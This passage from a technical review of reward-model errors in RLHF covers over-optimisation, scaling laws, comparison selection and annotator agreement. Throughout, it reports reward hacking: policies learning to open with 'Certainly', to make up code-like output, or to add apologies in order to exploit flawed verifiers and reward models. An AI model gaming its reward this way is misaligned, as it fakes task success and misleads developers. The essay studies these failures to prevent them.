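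The exchange combines two mistakes, ranking the excellent responses too low and the middling ones too high. The first mistake alone does much less harm. If the reward model puts the top tenth of responses at the bottom and keeps everything else in order, the average true reward is 0.800 at β = 0.1 and 0.880 at β = 0.02. If it puts the middle tenth above everything else, with the excellent responses just below, the averages are 0.652 and 0.534.

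Even a small group of overrated responses can greatly reduce the policy's true reward. Exchanging the top 1% of responses with the middle 1% leaves 98% of pairs in the right order, but at β = 0.02 it lowers the average true reward from 0.980 to 0.785. Reversing the order of the whole top tenth lowers it less.

A reward model therefore has to be right about whatever it scores highest. Suppose it ranks the eight responses from the earlier example D, A, B, C, E, F, G, H. Annotators would expose the mistake of ranking D first by comparing D with A, B or C, but not by comparing A, B and C with one another, because the model already has those three in the right order. The useful comparisons are between excellent responses and middling ones that the model may mistake for them. One way to find such pairs is to compare the responses that the current reward model scores highest, since these will include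 any middling responses it has mistaken for excellent ones.

### Why true reward can fall during training

In the exchange example, true reward rises and then falls as the optimisation gets stronger. It peaks at about 0.65 near β = 0.2, then over-optimisation lowers it to 0.53 at β = 0.02, while the average proxy reward climbs to 0.98.

An overrated response can damage the trained policy even if the starting policy rarely produces it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The proxy reward is 60% true value and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

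The policy starts with an average true value of 0.74. At β = 0.1 the average rises to 0.82, because the policy has mostly shifted from the second response to the first. At β = 0.02 the rare response makes up 86% of the output and the average falls to 0.47. A developer testing this reward model on random pairs of different responses from the starting policy would have measured 92% accuracy.

These figures describe the policy at the end of training. They don't conflict with Shang and colleagues' result that errors about very rare responses are benign, because that result holds only for a limited training time.

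Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall of true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against each proxy. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

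$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

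Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

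Their analysis also helps to separate harmful errors from merely wasteful ones. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected true reward of a response with proxy score $s$ is then

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the expected true reward rises by half of any gain in proxy reward. Such a reward model orders only 75% of random pairs correctly because the noise misorders responses throughout the ranking. But a high score is still good evidence of quality, so selecting for higher scores never lowers the expected true reward. Selecting for higher scores under the exchanged ranking does lower it, even though that ranking orders 84% of pairs correctly.

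Gao and colleagues did see the gold reward fall, so something other than this kind of noise must have contributed. They think the main cause was that the policy moved towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### How far more comparisons help

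Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further has no added benefit and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons also bring sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

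To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and let each choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The formula explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or more when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The results were similar for best-of-n and the exponential weighting, but no policy was trained.

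To show that a policy can achieve the gain, Aouad and colleagues use a round-robin, comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons, that means 774 responses. They also prove an upper limit on the gain for any set of pairs that the developer fixes in advance. With many comparisons and no tight constraint on the KL divergence, this limit is only about 1.4 times what the round-robin achieves.

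In this model, no fixed schedule can do much better than a round-robin, though a poor one can do much worse. For example, comparing pairs that share no responses shows which response wins each pair but not which winner is best, so adding pairs soon stops helping. But the model assumes that the quality of each response is an independent random draw, so comparisons provide no information about responses that annotators haven't seen. It also excludes schedules that depend on earlier results, such as the knockout and the Swiss system, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

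### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

The calculations assume that training finds every overrated response. In practice, the damage depends on whether the policy can learn to produce them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can easily add an apology to almost any answer.

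The clearest experiments use verifiers, which are programs or models that mark each response as correct or incorrect. A false positive gives a wrong response the top score, and a false negative gives a correct one the bottom score. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such errors while training small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also had a perfect verifier, so they could track true performance throughout.

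When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word. Its reasoning was still mostly correct, but its performance levelled off early because nearly every response earned full marks, which left it nothing to learn from.

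In another version, the word was "python", and performance collapsed. The policy learned to write code-like text and make up its output instead of working through the sum. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports final scores of 0.6% for "python", 64.3% for "Certainly" and 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the verifier wrongly accepted very few responses at the start. In one comparison, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it produces more errors.

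Gupta and Joshi also conclude from 58 studies that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Among random errors with the same overall effect on the signal, false positives did more harm than false negatives. In a coding experiment, the final score was 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

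Some false positives do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real test suites that accept some incorrect programs. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat during training, and the policy still improved. The test suites' mistakes are specific to each task, so the policy probably had no general trick to learn like the one involving "python".

A feature that the reward model overrates across many prompts, such as length, an apology or a confident opening, is much more dangerous than one overrated answer, which may never matter. This affects which middling responses are worth comparing with excellent ones.

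### How well accuracy predicts the result

If a few errors can cause most of the damage, ranking accuracy should be an unreliable guide to the policy a reward model will produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models, made by reversing different shares of the labels in the same training data. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the available improvement in true reward the policy achieved.

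The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Optimising against the proxies caused almost no decline when one model was the true reward, but nearly all the proxies caused a clear decline when another model was.

To find out which pairs were most informative, Wen and colleagues then sorted the responses to each prompt by true reward and measured accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of high-ranking and middling responses predicted the results best. Such pairs would show whether the reward model mistakes a middling response for an excellent one. For best-of-n, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of middling and low-ranking responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that mistakes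 lower in the ranking still matter for best-of-n because it optimises less aggressively.

The experiment supports testing reward models on pairs of excellent and middling responses, but it doesn't show that training on those pairs would produce a better model. Its proxy reward models also differed only in how many randomly chosen labels were wrong, and random mistakes are less likely than systematic ones to create a feature that a policy can exploit. Testing on the policy's own responses didn't consistently improve the predictions, which is some evidence that test responses don't have to come from the policy.

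*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. In five of the benchmark's six areas, a reward model has to score one good response above three worse ones, and it fails if it scores any of the worse ones higher. If a model gets each comparison right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it passes only 73% of these items.

In the first experiment, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. This is strong evidence that accuracy matters for best-of-n, at least with 16 samples.

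The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones, averaging around 60. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because the developers had started them from a different model than the policy (such as another fine-tuned version of the same Llama model) or trained them on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results.

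They reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so a reward model that caused a collapse later could still look as good as one that didn't. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about which reward models withstand long training. Shang and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of training, higher scores on this benchmark were even associated with smaller gains.

More recent work also warns against relying on averages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average proxy and true rewards misses disagreements about high-scoring responses, which have more influence on training, so it compares the full distributions of scores instead. In *CriticHack* (2026), the overall results of a visual reward model for training robots hid its poor performance on the outcomes that optimisation makes more common. The paper uses the exponential weighting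 to predict which outcomes those will be, so developers could use the same calculation to decide where to test a reward model most carefully.

### Leaving the middle out of training

If errors at the top matter most, a reward model may not need to score middling responses accurately. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) appear to support this in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, where they trained policies without the middling responses. Their method generates many responses to each prompt, scores all of them, and updates the policy only on the small subset whose rewards vary the most. This choice follows the earlier finding by Razin and colleagues that low reward variance slows training.

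Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of some number of the highest-scoring responses and some number of the lowest. If a subset includes a response that scores below the subset's average but leaves out one that scores even lower, swapping the two moves a score further from the average, which can't reduce the variance. The same holds above the average. Repeating such swaps removes everything in the middle, so after sorting the responses, a program only has to check how many to take from each end.

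The eight responses, A to H, have scores that fall from 0.7 to 0 in steps of 0.1. The subset of four with the highest variance is A, B, G and H, at 0.0925, compared with 0.0525 for all eight. The top four have a variance of only 0.0125. Training on the top four would also give C and D negative advantages, because the method measures each response against the subset's average.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with GRPO on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and chemistry questions, using models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Across six combinations of task, model and hardware, it came within 1% of ordinary GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast. On GSM8K, choosing the subset from both ends of the ranking worked better than choosing it at random, spacing the choices evenly through the ranking or keeping only the highest-scoring responses. The low-scoring responses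 evidently help the policy learn what to avoid.

Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. Updating a model takes much more memory than generating responses, so it can be faster to generate many and train on few. In the four single-processor settings, the method also chose from 32 or 64 responses per prompt, while ordinary GRPO generated 8 or 16. In the other two settings, both methods generated 512, and the speed-up was 1.7 times.

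The advantage may be smaller for models that write long chains of reasoning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating responses took 70% to more than 90% of each training step. Discarding responses after generating them saves little of that time. The paper compares 80 methods, but only 12 have reported figures for both how much less computation each response took and how much less generation the policy needed, so speed-ups from different studies are hard to compare.

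Xu and colleagues show that training can leave out middling responses, but not that a reward model can safely score them wrongly. Their rewards came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format, so a middling response had little chance of getting a top score. Suppose a learned reward model scored D at 0.8 instead of 0.4. The subset would become D, A, G and H. D would have the largest advantage of the four and would make up a quarter of the update instead of an eighth. Leaving out middling responses therefore makes it more important to recognise them, because the method can discard only those that the reward model scores as middling.

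## Whether the top stays the same as the policy improves

Responses that count as excellent at the start of training become ordinary later. Suppose a policy learns to match the best of 16 samples from the starting policy, as judged by a perfect scorer. Its average response then beats 16/17, or about 94%, of the starting policy's responses. Only 1 in 17 starting responses is that good, so both responses in a random starting pair are that good 0.35% of the time (1/17 × 1/17). If 100,000 such pairs were compared before training, only about 350 would contain two responses that good. In random pairs from the new policy, both responses are that good 39% of the time.

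After a second improvement of the same size, the old data has even fewer comparisons between responses as good as the policy's current ones. Taking the best of 16 from the new policy is the same as taking the best of 256 from the starting one, and the average response rises to the 99.6th percentile of the starting policy's responses. The original 100,000 comparisons would include one or two pairs in which both responses are above that point.

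The responses also become harder to tell apart. If the quality of the starting responses follows a normal distribution, two random ones differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but two from the best-of-16 policy differ by only 0.61. This could explain why scores bunched together as policies improved in *ArenaRL*.

A reward model can learn from two ordinary answers what also makes an excellent answer good, so these figures overstate the problem in one way. But they also understate it, because a trained policy may write responses that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

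### When an error about a rare response matters

Two earlier results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues proved that errors about the best responses do the most damage, and the starting policy rarely produces those responses. Yet Shang and colleagues proved that errors about responses the starting policy rarely produces hardly affect training.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "rare". The proof by Shang and colleagues sets a condition on the combined probability of all the wrongly scored responses. Each response in the top tenth may have a probability of one in a billion, but together they make up 10% of the starting policy's output. If the reward model misjudges them all by up to a full point, the proof can't rule out a shift of five percentage points in the policy's output, however short the training. It therefore offers little reassurance about such a reward model.

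For a single rare response, the two results apply to different points in training. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the policy that training with a KL penalty would eventually reach. Shang and colleagues' result covers training for a limited time, with exact updates and no penalty.

An example shows what happens in between. Suppose a reward model scores one response a full point above all the others, although it is no better than they are. Its starting probability is $p$ and its current probability is $\pi$. We can treat the other responses as one, with no features in common with the overrated response. The advantages are then $1-\pi$ and $-\pi$, so the two logits move apart at a rate of $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Without a penalty, the overrated response reaches half of the policy's output after roughly

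$$\frac{1}{2p}+\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

units of training time. With a penalty, its odds at the end of training are its starting odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Starting probability | Time to reach half of output, no penalty | Final share, β = 0.2 | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |
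| 1 in a billion | 500 million | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 33% |

In the first row, the overrated response makes up only 0.2% of the output after 250 units and 1% after 450, but it passes 50% at 506 and 99% at about 560. An error that looks harmless to a developer who stops at 400 units would therefore ruin the policy by 600. The formal guarantee runs out long before the policy actually becomes unsafe. For a tolerance of one percentage point, it lasts only 0.3 units.

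The table also shows that errors at the top don't always dominate in the end. At β = 0.1, a one-point error about a single response has little effect even on the final policy if the response starts out much rarer than one in 22,000. That threshold falls very quickly as the penalty weakens. A real policy may also start producing a rare response sooner than this example suggests, because making similar responses more likely raises its probability too.

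Which responses are rare depends on the current policy, so the rare responses are different by the time a developer collects new comparisons partway through training. Each batch only has to make the reward model accurate on what the policy will produce before the next batch arrives, which is a much smaller task than making it accurate on every response the policy might eventually learn to write.

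### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Anthropic researchers adopted repeated collection in 2022 after finding that their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where data was scarce. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests the practice over four rounds. In each round, its researchers had the latest policy write pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of human annotators. They then fitted a much smaller proxy reward model and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy. They usually repeated each experiment eight times.

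The first-round policy collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200, and its true reward, as measured by the large model, fell below zero. After four rounds, when each round restarted from the original policy, the true reward stayed above zero at the same divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The study compared training the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, and on all comparisons so far. Using all of them worked best, but by the fourth round that meant four times as many comparisons, which could explain the lead. The better evidence that fresh comparisons help is that the newest 1,000 alone produced a much better policy than the first 1,000 had.

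One reason to keep the old comparisons is that a policy restarted from the original has to work through the ordinary responses again before it reaches the good ones. Restarting was the most reliable approach, since policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a newer reward model.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went further and updated both models after every 64 comparisons. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and simulated annotators with a larger reward model trained on real human choices. They made one comparison for each of up to 200,000 prompts. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. They project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but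 this extrapolates well beyond the amounts they tested.

Fresh data was only one part of that method. It also added a small positive constant to every training signal, and without that constant, performance rose and then collapsed even as new comparisons kept arriving. To choose a pair for each prompt, the method had the policy generate 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every possible pair. The simulated annotator then judged the pair on which those predictions varied most.

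A simpler version also updated after every 64 comparisons but chose two of the 16 responses at random, and it produced a worse policy from the same number of comparisons. This is direct evidence that the choice of pairs affects the trained policy. However, the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the same simulator judged the final policies, neither of which would be true with real annotators.

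### Old comparisons and borrowed responses

Collecting new judgements takes time and money, so some researchers adapt the reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the original comparisons to resemble the current policy's output. Each pair of responses, $y_c$ and $y_r$, gets the weight

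$$w=\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the one that wrote the responses. They show that without this correction, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, because a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will fit them best where it has the most data. Retraining the reward model with these weights at intervals gave better policies than standard methods on summarisation and chat.

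Reweighting can't add information that the old comparisons lack. For the best-of-16 policy, the weights vary so much that 100,000 comparisons provide only about as much information as 1,500 equally weighted ones. For the best-of-256 policy, they provide about as much as six. Ackermann and colleagues note that flattening the weights makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias. Their method therefore seems best suited to a policy that hasn't changed much.

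*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach that needs no new labels. It keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, which made the policy's true reward rise faster.

Developers can also use strong responses from another model. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, a reward model trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a worse policy than one trained on the policy's own pairs, and using both sets gave the highest win rate. But the combined set had about 10,000 pairs, twice as many as either set alone. Without a reward model trained on 10,000 of the policy's own pairs, we can't tell whether Gemini's responses or the extra data raised the win rate. Training the policy to imitate Gemini's responses directly also worked better than training only on comparisons between them.

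The result about rare responses suggests another explanation besides the superficial features that Zhang and colleagues suspected. A small policy would almost never write what Gemini writes, so a reward model can become more accurate about Gemini's responses without giving better guidance on the policy's own responses.

The policy's own best responses avoid this problem, and finding them mainly takes more sampling. On average, 34 samples from the starting policy contain two from the top seventeenth. The old reward model has to pick them out, so annotators can also catch responses it overrates. These comparisons should probably supplement ordinary ones, because Pukdee and colleagues found that sampling more high-scoring responses made reward models less accurate on all three of their tasks.

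### Pairing near-equals

A Swiss tournament would find strong pairs automatically, because the leaders meet one another after a few rounds. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos recommend their version, which favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, when the annotation budget is tight.

However, an outcome can be unpredictable either because the responses are equally good or because the reward model's estimates are too uncertain to show which is better. If all 100 of Asghari and colleagues' networks gave a pair even odds, the variance of their predictions would be zero. If, for another pair, half the networks gave one response a 90% chance and the other half gave it 10%, the variance would be 0.16. A Swiss rule would treat the two pairs alike because the average prediction is 50% for both.

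Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Their method avoids comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." because both give the same answer, so an annotator's preference between them would add nothing useful. It instead compares "positive" with "Neutral", which requires the annotator to judge the comment's sentiment.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys two other rules. One selects the pair with the largest predicted difference in reward, on the grounds that annotators judge such pairs more reliably. The other chooses pairs for their Fisher information, a measure of how much a set of comparisons reveals about the reward model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the features of the two responses, one comparison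 contributes

$$p\,(1-p)\,(x_a-x_b)(x_a-x_b)^{\top}$$

The first factor is largest for near-equals, and the rest is larger for responses that differ more in content. Doubling the difference in features quadruples the contribution, which would offset a change in win probability from 50% to 93%. A developer looking for close comparisons should therefore choose responses that reach similar scores in different ways, such as a short accurate answer and a long flattering one.

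Two responses that get equal scores from the reward model may differ greatly in quality. These pairs are the most useful to compare, because they reveal overrated responses and annotators can often judge them easily. If two strong responses are almost equally good, the judgement is harder but a mistake matters less, since either would be a good response for the policy to learn.

### How often annotators agree on close pairs

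Close pairs are harder to judge. Suppose one standard deviation of quality in the earlier calculation equals one Bradley-Terry point. For two responses from the starting policy with the average gap, an annotator picks the better one 76% of the time. For two from the best-of-16 policy, this falls to 65%. For the majority to be right 90% of the time, it takes five annotators in the first case and about 17 in the second.

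Measured agreement is also fairly low when the pairs are not chosen for being close. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators agreed with a public dataset's original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% that the dataset's creators had reported. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares systems that write long research answers. Human judges agreed less when comparing six systems, several of them similar in quality, than when comparing three that were clearly strong, middling and weak.

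*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) breaks its results down by strength of preference. Participants compared two answers to one of their own queries. Both answers came from the same leading model, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5, but only one drew on the model's memory of the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again.

| First verdict | Same response preferred again |
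|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These annotators changed their own answers, so differences in taste between annotators can't explain the changes. The researchers responded by fitting their reward model only to the strong preferences. The sample is small, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so typical pairs from one policy might be even harder to judge.

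A much larger test found far higher agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judged each pair. The researchers held out one person's verdict whenever all the others agreed. The held-out person agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference was weak, and every time when it was moderate or strong.

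This method excludes many disagreements. If three people split two to one, holding out either member of the majority leaves two people who disagree, so the test counts only the dissenter's verdict. The reported totals fit 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones, with every split among the weak preferences. Unanimity on 95% of pairs is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Perhaps the public dataset omits many contested pairs. The test supports the idea that disagreement concentrates in close pairs, but its percentages shouldn't be read as typical agreement rates.

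### When to repeat a comparison

A developer can deal with unreliable verdicts by asking several people about the same pair or by collecting more pairs. If each annotator picks the better response with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so 59% agreement implies that each is right about 71% of the time. The majority of three annotators would then be right about 80% of the time.

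As a rule of thumb, when fitting a model to many labels, a label that is right with probability $p$ is worth $(2p-1)^2$ of a perfect one. If labels are right 71% of the time, one label on each of three new pairs is worth 0.53 perfect labels in total, while the majority verdict of three people on one pair is worth 0.35. New pairs are therefore the better choice if they cost nothing to prepare. The last column of the table shows how much a new pair must cost before three verdicts on one pair become better value.

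| One verdict is right | Majority of three is right | Repeating pays if preparing a pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.7 judgements |
| 71% | 80% | 1.0 judgement |
| 84% | 93% | 2.3 judgements |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, estimates that each human judgement cost between 10 and 70 cents and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Generating two more chat responses usually costs much less, so collecting a new pair is normally better than judging the same pair again. Repeat judgements become more attractive for long research reports or software tasks, where writing a response can cost more than judging it. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree gives the same majority verdict with an average of 2.4 judgements instead of three, and lowers the threshold in the middle row to 0.4.

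The rule of thumb assumes that mistakes are independent, and more data doesn't remove mistakes that many labels share. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, whereas adding carefully checked pairs helped. Those checks involved more than repeated votes, so the result doesn't show that repeated votes alone would have helped.

Repeating a comparison is also worthwhile when a single verdict has large consequences. A mistaken result in the final of a knockout can put several inferred pairs in the wrong order, and a wrong label in a small test set can change which reward model a developer selects. Comparisons in which an annotator prefers an ordinary response to the one the reward model scores highest are worth repeating too, because if the annotator is right, the reward model is overrating a response that the policy may soon produce far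 more often.
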